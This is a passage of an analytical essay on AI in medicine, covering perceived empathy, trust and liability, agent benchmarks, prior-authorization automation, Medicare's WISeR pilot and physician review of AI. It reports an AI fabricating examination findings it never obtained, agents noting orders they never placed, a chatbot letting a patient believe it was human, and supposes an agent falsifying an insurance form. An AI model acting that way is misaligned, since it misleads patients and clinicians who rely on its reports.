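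Advice labeled as the joint work of a physician and AI did no better than advice labeled as AI alone, which is a problem for the case for hybrid care. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar penalty among 1,276 adults, who rated a physician as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if they read that the physician used AI, even if only for administration.

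The same pattern holds for emotional support. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine experiments with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply. Participants felt more supported when they thought a person had written the reply. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, perhaps because people doubt that a machine can feel or care.

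Readers tend to rate a reply lower when they know AI wrote it, but this penalty is often smaller than the advantage of the chatbot's wording. Ruben and colleagues varied both the real author and the stated one. When replies were correctly labeled, ChatGPT's scored 3.30 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' scored 2.58. Readers also trusted ChatGPT's replies more (3.58 against 3.12). ChatGPT's empathy score rose to 3.65 when readers thought a physician had written its replies. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found results less favorable to AI among 1,455 people. They preferred AI's replies by 0.30 points out of 5, but were less satisfied when they learned that the author was AI than when they learned it was a person.

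Some newer experiments find little or no penalty for labeling a response as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), participants rated advice to people facing a breakup. They preferred GPT-4's advice to human advice, and the label had no clear effect in the first experiment. However, the researchers had picked the texts that sounded most human, which may have weakened the label's effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that onlookers rated AI as more compassionate than trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written what. But these onlookers were judging comfort meant for somebody else, which is easier than being comforted themselves.

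People who need comfort may want it from a person even if they rate an AI's replies higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether each reply would come from a human or an AI. In three experiments, they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time but gave higher ratings to the replies they got when they chose AI. The preference was modest and most of the situations were imaginary, but the results suggest that some people want something from a reply beyond its wording.

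A chatbot can make patients believe that someone cares about them by letting them think it is a person. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, 2025) describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about refills and appointments with "Jennifer" at her clinic. When she came in and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. It had helped her, but she had mistaken it for a person. *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI* (Lantos) argues that perceived compassion no longer depends on what individual clinicians can give. That is true of how compassion is perceived, but if Mrs. Doyle wants a person to care whether she can climb her stairs, the AI can only pass on the concern of people who do care.

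### Use is not the same as acceptance

Many people already ask chatbots about their health. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that hundreds of millions do so every week. OpenAI has a product to sell, and its figure doesn't separate people who ask a chatbot instead of a physician from those who want help understanding what their physician said.

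Survey results on whether patients accept AI depend heavily on the question. Campos cites a survey in which six in ten patients said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI. The ACP's 2026 ethics paper gives a nearly identical figure, possibly from the same survey. Campos's figure predates language models, and the question was about a physician who uses AI. A patient who dislikes that idea might dislike AI alone even more, or might reasonably think that a physician who has to consult a machine is a poor one.

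In July 2025, Landrum and colleagues asked 1,502 Americans to read advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT and answer, "In your view, should [PATIENT] take the advice given by [SOURCE]?" Participants rated the human nurse's advice as the most credible, but whether the advice matched what they expected to hear mattered at least as much as who gave it. Participants who were skeptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. AI might therefore reach some patients who avoid doctors.

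People's behavior can also differ from what they tell researchers. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The link was saved by 19.3% of participants when the advice was attributed to a physician, 18.5% when it was attributed to AI and 22.9% when it was attributed to both, and these differences could be due to chance. People can save a link out of curiosity, so this doesn't mean that they would rely on the service. A better survey would offer a real choice, such as an AI consultation today or a physician in three weeks at the same price, and vary the wait and the price to see when people switch.

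### What makes trust justified

Mrs. Doyle can't check whether the new drug suits her heart and kidneys, so she has to trust someone else's judgment. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed this problem in *The Limits of Organization*, which Garicano quotes in Silicon Continent. Nobody can inspect information before buying it, because whoever has inspected it already has it, and those who hold information may have reasons to distort it. Trust gets around the problem efficiently, but it is hard to buy. If you have to buy it, Arrow wrote, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought." If an insurer paid Mrs. Doyle to take her pills, the payment might well make her suspect that something was wrong with them.

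For Garicano, trust in this sense is the expectation that the other party will still be around tomorrow and would damage its reputation by betraying you, which is different from a belief in its competence. Mrs. Doyle's physician meets both conditions, since she will see Mrs. Doyle again next month and has a reputation to lose. A chatbot has no reputation to lose, however accurate it is, but the company that runs it does.

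Suppose an adviser gains $g$ by betraying patients. With probability $q$ the betrayal comes to light, and it then costs the adviser $L$. Betrayal doesn't pay if

$$qL > g.$$

Suppose a drug maker secretly offers $40 for each patient steered to its product. A physician with 50 suitable patients could make $2,000. If exposure would end a career worth $3 million, even a 2% chance of it means an expected loss of $60,000, so the physician has a strong financial reason to refuse. A company whose AI treats a million such patients could make $40 million. Even with a 50% chance of exposure, the scandal would have to cost the company more than $80 million to deter it.

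A company's liability can therefore partly substitute for a physician's reputation, but only if the penalty grows with the number of patients. The company is easier to police in one respect, because an auditor could find the same bias much more easily in a million logged recommendations than in one physician's 50 prescriptions. But a lawsuit requires proof of harm, and if Mrs. Doyle's kidneys get worse, the company can blame her ibuprofen. A young company might also go bankrupt before she could collect, which would violate Garicano's condition that the other party still be there to pay.

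A track record is better evidence of competence than anything most physicians can offer. If auditors found no serious errors in 10,000 of an AI's cases like Mrs. Doyle's, its true rate of serious errors would very likely be below 3 in 10,000 (with no errors in $n$ cases, the upper 95% confidence limit is about $3/n$). No physician treats that many people with her combination of diseases. But the record applies only to the version the auditors tested, which the company may replace next month. A good record also doesn't show what the AI will recommend when the company's interests and the patient's diverge, unless the auditors looked for such cases.

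Mrs. Doyle's knowledge of her physician comes mostly from one conversation about her kidneys six years ago, so it has almost no statistical value. But it is some evidence of the physician's motives, because the physician gave her bad news when reassurance would have been easier. An AI system that dealt honestly with her for six years would give her similar evidence, provided the company didn't change the system during that time. Even before then, independent audits and penalties that match the company's gains could justify a good deal of trust in the system, without anyone having to believe that it cares.

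### Trust, adherence and health

Trust matters to the comparison of AI with physicians only if it changes what patients do. Landrum and colleagues cite research in which patients who trust medical professionals are more likely to follow treatment recommendations. Shah and colleagues cite systematic reviews that link seeing the same physician over time with lower mortality.

Neither link proves that trust improves health. A patient whose last treatment worked has reason both to trust her physician and to take the next drug. Patients may also do better with a familiar physician because she remembers their history, whether or not they trust her. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system could remember every earlier visit almost perfectly. If memory is what helps, AI might provide much of the benefit of continuity, which many patients no longer get from physicians.

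In the earlier calculation, a physician made up for her lower accuracy by persuading fewer than one extra patient in a hundred to follow the plan. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered people's stated willingness to follow advice by at least 0.31 standard deviations. If even a small part of that drop carried over to real patients, it could outweigh the AI's advantage in accuracy. But the participants were reading about somebody else's problem and had no treatment to follow themselves.

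Trust probably matters most when advice is surprising. Mrs. Doyle has to accept a diabetes drug for her heart and give up a painkiller that works. Landrum and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe advice that went against their expectations, especially when the stakes were high, even though all of it was accurate. Mrs. Doyle might be more willing to accept such advice from a source she already trusts.

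Richter and colleagues found no study that directly assessed long-term trust in AI communication. A trial could settle much of the question by giving patients the same correct treatment plan from their own physician, an unfamiliar physician or an AI system identified as such. Pharmacy records would show which patients collected the drug and were still refilling it six months later. If patients did as well with the AI as with their own physician, trust would lose most of its medical importance as an argument for human physicians. If they did equally badly with the AI and the unfamiliar physician, an existing relationship with the adviser would matter more than whether the adviser was human.

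### The risk of a fluent answer

More trust is not always better. A patient's trust is well placed to the extent that she follows good advice and questions bad advice, which one could measure as

$$J = P(\text{follows}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{follows}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

Suppose a warmer manner raises the share of patients who follow correct advice from 70% to 85%, and the share who follow wrong advice from 60% to 75%. $J$ stays at 10 points, because patients are more compliant but no better at telling correct advice from wrong. They may still be better off. If the AI is right 95% of the time, then among 1,000 patients about 142 more follow correct advice and about 8 more follow wrong advice. The warmer manner helps on balance unless following wrong advice does about 19 times as much harm as following correct advice does good, which can happen when the AI misses a heart attack.

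Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician made serious errors while remaining professional and articulate. It left out important questions and didn't properly screen for self-harm in a case of depression. It scored 67% at detecting warning signs, against 87% for the physicians. In another case, it told the patient to "follow my finger," which was impossible because it has no finger.

It also sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had obtained, including what a stethoscope would have picked up. The researchers call this "contextual completion," because the AI fills in whatever the rest of the case makes likely. An AI that had settled on a harmless cause might tell Mrs. Doyle over a video link that her lungs sound clear, and she would have no way of knowing that it hadn't listened to them.

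The physicians spoke less fluently when they were less sure of the condition, so a patient could hear their doubt. AI co-clinician sounded equally confident whether or not it had asked the right questions. Shah and colleagues recommend that such systems distinguish between what they observed, what the patient reported, and what they inferred. If the AI told Mrs. Doyle that it had only inferred that her lungs were clear, she would know to ask someone to listen to them.

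## Whether AI can handle records, referrals and insurers

Suppose Mrs. Doyle understands her condition and wants the new drug, but doesn't have it yet. Someone has to get her old heart ultrasound from another hospital so that the cardiologist can see what has changed. Someone has to reconcile her drug lists, because her physician, nephrologist and pharmacy each have a different dose of her diuretic, and none has the ibuprofen on its list. Someone also has to order the blood test, and the cardiologist's first free appointment is eleven weeks away. The insurer now has the missing ultrasound report but has refused again, this time because she hasn't tried a cheaper drug, so someone has to write an appeal.

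AI could fail at this work because it can't do it correctly, such as finding the right report and attaching it to the right form, or because hospitals, pharmacies and insurers don't accept it as entitled to do the work. A better model can fix the first problem but not the second, since a pharmacy won't fill even a correct prescription from a system that isn't allowed to prescribe.

### How much time the work takes

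*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Christine Sinsky and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known measurement of how physicians spend their working day. Observers followed 57 physicians in four specialties, who spent 49% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. Many also worked an hour or two at home in the evening. The study predates AI scribes, and some of the 49% went to reading results and thinking about them, which is medical rather than clerical work.

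The usual figures on prior authorization come from the AMA, whose 2024 survey had practices reporting about 39 requests per physician per week. These took physicians and their staff 13 hours, or 20 minutes per request. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization and the practices estimated their own hours, so the true hours may be lower.

### How PhysicianBench tests an agent

The most demanding test of ability is *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 100 tasks from real electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, a primary care physician sends a specialist a question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and physicians reviewed each one. The patient records are real, but the researchers removed the patients' identities and changed some details.

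The agent starts with written instructions and has to search the record for everything else. Some of its 14 tools search for laboratory results, notes or prescriptions, and others create a drug order, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. The tools use the same data standard as commercial record systems. Each order changes a working copy of the record, so the researchers can check whether the agent placed it. A task takes 27 steps on average.

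In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency (too little of the hormone cortisol) writes that she is more tired and that her blood pressure is unstable. Liu and colleagues score the task at six checkpoints. The agent has to:

- find her doses, hormone levels and blood pressure readings
- recognize that 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day is at the low end of the usual range
- propose specific new doses
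- create a cardiology referral
- say what to do if she doesn't improve
- write a complete plan with no unsafe advice.

The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total. Software checks the orders, a language model grades the reasoning against a rubric, and some checkpoints combine the two methods. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The researchers published a run of the adrenal task in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

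### The difference between 46% and 28%

The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded in 46.3% of its attempts. It tried each task three times and succeeded all three times on only 28% of tasks. If it had the same 46.3% chance on every task, that figure would have been about 10%, since $0.463^3 \approx 0.10$. So it could do some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. It succeeded at least once on an estimated 57% of tasks, which leaves about 29% that it completed only some of the time.

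Those tasks should worry a clinic more than the ones the agent always fails, which staff would soon learn not to give it. If a clinic saw the agent complete a randomly chosen task once, it could expect the agent to succeed on both of the next two attempts only about 60% of the time (28 divided by 46.3). Mrs. Doyle gets one attempt, and nobody will know beforehand whether it will succeed.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the agent look less useful than it is. With 6.7 checkpoints per task and independent failures, an agent that passed a share $p$ of checkpoints would complete $p^{6.7}$ of the tasks. It could pass 89% of checkpoints and still complete only 46% of tasks, and it would have to pass more than 99% to complete 95% of tasks.

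Many of GPT-5.5's failures had little to do with paperwork. Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of its failed checkpoints, usually because it left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan, and rarely because it reached a wrong conclusion. Another 19.4% were failures to act, and in most of these the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. In Mrs. Doyle's case, it would write that she needed a cardiologist but never create the referral. A physician skimming the note could easily miss that.

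Results also differed by specialty. GPT-5.5 completed 59% of endocrinology tasks and 56% of cardiology tasks, but 29% of those in nephrology and urology. Mrs. Doyle needs all three fields. These figures are rough because there were only 6 tasks in cardiology and 8 in nephrology and urology. Physicians also forget referrals, but the published results include no physician scores for comparison.

Whether such an agent saves time depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose a task takes staff $m$ minutes by hand, checking the agent's work takes $r$ minutes, and repairing a failure takes $f$ minutes. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ saves

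$$m - r - (1-p)f$$

minutes per task. If $m$ is 20, $f$ is 25 and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, a three-minute check leaves a saving of 3.5 minutes. A ten-minute check turns that into a loss of 3.5 minutes. Three minutes may be too short to notice an order that isn't there.

### Shorthand requests and patients' answers

The tasks in PhysicianBench state explicitly what the agent should do. Physicians at work are rarely so explicit, and only the patient knows some of the facts. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which uses real hospital records to test assistants under these conditions. Each of its 324 sessions has four requests from a physician, who may refer to earlier findings with a phrase like "given all this." The assistant has to decide whether to search the record, question a simulated patient, or do both.

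The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed all four requests in 23.5% of English sessions when passing meant meeting at least 60% of the grading criteria, and in 8.0% when it meant meeting at least 75%. At the 60% threshold, it passed 67.7% of individual requests. If the requests were independent, a model with that pass rate would pass all four about 21% of the time, so the low session score is mostly the result of the individual failure rate compounding over four requests.

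The 14 models averaged 82.6% on looking up a single fact and 76.1% on writing to the record, but only 47.5% on gathering information from several sources. They scored 26.4 points lower on requests that involved questioning the patient than on those that needed only the record. Reconciling Mrs. Doyle's drugs requires three lists and a conversation about painkillers, so it combines the two tasks the models did worst on. But the patients' answers were fixed in advance, so an assistant couldn't improve them by asking better questions.

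### Newer models and real screens

The published PhysicianBench results stop at GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Models have since become better at general computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about twice as long.

The closest thing to a newer medical score comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the messages and results in physicians' inboxes. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated its work clinically safe 99% of the time across 325 tasks, and that physicians found it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. In one task, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and a separate note for the chart, without sending the message or signing the note.

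This is a big achievement, but the 46% and 99% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the success rate has doubled. PhysicianBench requires the AI to complete the whole task, whereas a draft can be safe and helpful even if a clinician has to finish it. Safety also depends partly on the clinician who reads the draft before anyone acts on it.

Other recent tests suggest that AI has improved more at finding information than at using it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compared 10 models and found them better at locating evidence in a chart than at combining it or diagnosing from it. Scale Labs tested 16 agent systems, the best of which reached the right answer 76.1% of the time. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when right answers counted only if the agent had investigated soundly, and every system too rarely reported that it couldn't decide.

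Clinicians seem to use AI for work with records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and draft notes.

Most of these tests also don't make the agent use the software that physicians complain about. PhysicianBench supplies clean data on request. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, from the same Stanford group, imitates the screens of a commercial record system, where an agent has to find the right tab, read scanned reports, notice a result that nobody flagged, and sign an order rather than leave it as a draft. The group plans a version of PhysicianBench that runs on these screens, but it has no results yet. Current models would probably score above 46% on the existing test, though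 that figure is probably too high for an agent under real working conditions.

### What ability cannot supply

An AI agent can click the button to sign an order, but the signature has legal force only if the signer has the authority to give it, and in general AI has none. Legislators could change that by licensing AI. Hospitals already use standing orders to work around the same limit for people. For example, a physician approves a rule in advance, and a nurse gives flu vaccines to everyone who fits it. A similar rule could let an agent order Mrs. Doyle's blood test two weeks after any new prescription of this kind. No clinician would look at her case first, so AI alone would provide her care for that step.

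Hospital privileges are a hospital's permission for a particular clinician to treat patients there. They exist so that the hospital knows who is working there and can stop them if necessary. A hospital could create an equivalent for software, with a list of permitted actions and a way to suspend the software, although the rules that govern hospitals might also have to change.

After a refusal, an insurer may offer a telephone call between its physician and the patient's. An agent could argue Mrs. Doyle's case on that call, perhaps better than a physician who has four minutes and hasn't opened the chart, but a rule about who may speak prevents it. Insurers or regulators could replace the call with a written exchange. Insurers have some reason to keep the call, though, because clinics will contest fewer refusals if they have to use a physician's expensive time to do it.

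A favor is different because no rule creates it. Mrs. Doyle's physician phones a cardiologist she trained with, who agrees to see Mrs. Doyle on Thursday after the last appointment. This works because the physician seldom asks and the cardiologist trusts her when she says a case is urgent. An agent could send the same request to forty cardiologists in a second, so they would all have good reason to ignore it. They might give the agent some of that trust if a clinic could show that the patients the agent had called urgent nearly always were. A booking system that ranked patients by urgency would also make favors less necessary, and it would be fairer to patients whose physicians don't know any cardiologists.

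*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes that clinicians keep their current authority. An "AI resident" would prepare low-risk, routine work with its sources attached for a clinician to review, and the system would deliberately slow the process before risky steps. This suits agents that omit one order in a long task. But if agents become much more reliable, the clinician's review will account for most of the time a task still takes, and there will be more pressure to let agents act without review.

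### Automation on both sides of a request

Clinics and insurers are automating prior authorization at the same time. In January, AJMC (2026) described shared templates in ChatGPT for Healthcare that help staff draft the supporting documents. By November, OpenAI was offering agents that do more of this work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes an MRI request, for which staff have to find information in the patient's record and retype it into the insurer's website. The agent does this by clicking and typing as a person would.

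*CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports that companies are applying these agents to work such as referrals and prior authorization. The companies include Cigna, an insurer; CVS Health, which owns another large insurer; and Abridge and Ambience, which sell software to clinicians. One OpenAI agent might eventually fill in Mrs. Doyle's form, and another might read it.

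*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026) tests AI agents on 135 tasks involving prior authorizations, appeals and equipment orders. The agent works across a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a rival test, points out that *HealthAdminBench* includes no live conversation with a patient or another clinician. *HealthAdminBench* therefore omits the telephone call after a refusal.

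### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The largest public experiment on the insurer's side is WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required advance approval. Since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for procedures such as steroid injections and some back surgery. Six private companies use AI to help review the requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

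The pilot started badly. Between January and March, Medicare's administrators wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group's article, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), says the records it obtained show widespread delays and reports of patient harm. Federal officials told Tahir (2026) that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July to keep the pilot.

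WISeR seems to have reduced the use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services didn't change significantly. The data also include patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot doesn't affect, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger. Experts consider these procedures low in value for most patients, so much of the fall may be beneficial. But the figures don't distinguish procedures that the companies rightly refused from those that clinics gave up requesting.

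In the pilot states, AI came with more approval requests, and there is no sign that it brought faster care. Patients who had previously needed no approval now had to wait for one. No published study seems to show whether AI agents have shortened the wait for approval from private insurers. OpenAI measured its agents' performance, safety and cost, but not how many days patients waited for an answer.

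There is good reason to expect more approval requests if AI makes them less expensive to review. An insurer gains from requiring approval if the savings from refusals exceed the cost of reviewing requests. Suppose a service costs $1,000 and a review costs $40. Requiring approval saves the insurer money if it refuses more than 4% of requests. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $4, that threshold falls to 0.4%, and requiring approval saves money for many more services. Clinics may then spend at least as much time on requests overall as they do now, even if each request takes less time.

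### Appeals written by AI

Making it easier to appeal insurers' refusals could help patients more than making it easier to request approval. According to the health policy organization KFF, in recent years patients and clinics have appealed only about a tenth of refused requests in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but have won about four-fifths of those appeals. Many patients evidently go without treatment that an appeal would have secured, although the cases people appeal are probably the strongest.

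Time is a likely reason. If Mrs. Doyle's appeal takes a nurse 40 minutes, it costs the invented clinic $60, and the clinic earns nothing even if she gets her drug. If an agent writes the letter and her physician reads it for two minutes, the appeal costs $8 plus the price of the agent.

Appeals could also change how insurers behave. Suppose a reviewer that earns a fee for each refusal loses it when an appeal succeeds, as in WISeR. If patients appeal a share $a$ of refusals and win a share $w$ of those appeals, the reviewer keeps

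$$1 - aw$$

of its fees. With $a$ at 10% and $w$ at 80%, it keeps 92%, so a wrongful refusal is nearly always profitable. If agents raised $a$ to 90% and patients went on winning as often, it would keep 28%. They would probably win less often, because agents would appeal weak cases too, and insurers might answer a flood of letters with automatic rejections. Evidence on how AI-written appeals actually fare is still missing.

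### Measuring whether the treatment arrives

The best measure of an agent at this work is the share of patients who receive what their physician ordered within a set time, such as 30 days, without staff having to step in. For Mrs. Doyle, that means she has the drug, the cardiologist has seen her, and someone has acted on her blood test. Counting approvals alone would record a success even if a patient had given up before her approval came through.

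A health system could randomly assign such orders to an agent or to its usual staff. If staff succeed 85% of the time, researchers would need about 2,200 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than three percentage points worse. At the AMA's rate of 39 prior authorization requests per physician per week, 100 physicians would generate enough requests in little more than a week. Referrals would take longer.

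The researchers should count all the time staff spend, including time spent checking the agent's work. They should also compare every form with the record, because an agent under pressure to win approvals might write that Mrs. Doyle had tried the cheaper drug when she had not. They could run each task several times on copies of the records and report the share of tasks the agent completes successfully every time.

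They should also note why each failure happened. A better model might avoid attaching the wrong ultrasound report, but if the insurer would speak only to a physician, someone would have to change that rule.

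## Whether a supervising physician makes AI safer or less accurate

If an AI agent picks the wrong dose for a patient, the mistake does no harm as long as somebody notices in time. The usual safeguard is to have a physician check every plan before anyone acts on it. Whether this makes care safer depends on how many errors the physician catches and how many she adds.

As before, let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the physician fixes, and $f$ the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. Review raises accuracy only if

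$$(1-a)\,c > a f.$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the physician corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors, and she fixes 40 of them. If she also wrongly changes 5% of its 900 correct answers, she adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls to 89.5%. If she wrongly changes only 2%, she adds 18, and accuracy rises to 92.2%. Her review lowers accuracy if she wrongly changes more than about 4.4% of the correct answers, and she could hardly tell from her own experience whether she does.

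Errors also differ in how much they hurt. If the average error she fixes does harm $h_c$ and the average error she adds does harm $h_f$, review reduces total harm if

$$(1-a)\,c\,h_c > a f\,h_f.$$

The physician who fixes 40 errors and adds 45 lowers accuracy, but she still makes patients safer if the errors she fixes are on average over 12.5% more serious than the ones she adds. This could easily happen if she stops a scan whose dye would damage Mrs. Doyle's kidneys, and her own mistakes are mostly unnecessary blood tests. The physician who also fixes 40 errors but adds only 18 raises accuracy, yet she does harm overall if the errors she adds are on average more than about 2.2 times as serious as the ones she fixes, for example because she cancels scans for blood clots when patients look well.

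### What happened when people worked with AI

Most experiments report only how well the pair did, not $c$ and $f$. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the result for cases where the AI was better, in which the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

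One team in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. The AI also identified birds with 73% accuracy, but people scored 81%, and people using the AI scored 90%. People must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. They must have overruled at least 5% of its correct answers on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the same physician could improve an AI's plans in her own specialty and make them worse in another.

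It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, so as many as 86 may not have been. Some used students or online workers, who have less to add than a physician does. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as in hybrid care.

The same pattern appears in studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on the subject. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and again did worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less reliable than the first because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI by itself and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each step of the agents' work.

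A more directly relevant 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone or the better of the two working alone, according to Medical Economics. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally helped the clinicians, and that they did better when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

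These averages support Emanuel's position over Wachter's, but only on a narrow measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from humans and AI working together, but that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### Trials with physicians and language models

The best-known trial of this kind, by Goh and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians, half with a language model and half with only the usual reference materials, worked through up to six written cases. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% alone, according to epocrates. A 2025 trial tested decisions about patients'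 care and found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

In the 2024 trial, about a third of the participants had never used generative AI before. Researchers have since tried teaching physicians to use it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, completed by 58 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

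In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician. They tested 70 physicians using the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case separately from the physician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and критique both analyses. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

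So a better workflow removed most of the gap the earlier trial found. Some of the gap may remain, because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's own answers, and a difference that isn't significant in a sample that small could still be real. The benefit came mostly from preventing bad performances. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

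There is some evidence that physicians can improve on what AI does alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases. Written cases are about the hardest setting for showing such a benefit, because the physician has no information about the patient that the AI lacks.

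### AI as the reviewer in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had AI check clinicians instead of the reverse. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if all is well, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up warning for a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before going on, but can then ignore it.

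*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to graded a sample of the notes. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, so the graders were strict. Pairs of graders also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child to a specialist, and that the child would otherwise have just gone home.

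In the opening weeks, clinicians who saw the warnings left a red one unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings but didn't display them. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower than in the comparison group during the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower afterward.

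The randomized trial that Ranji cites came next and added no incentives to use the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients. They estimate that AI prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 prevented to 1 added. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it rules out a very large benefit, but a smaller, useful one remains possible. Detecting a modest effect on hospital stays and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

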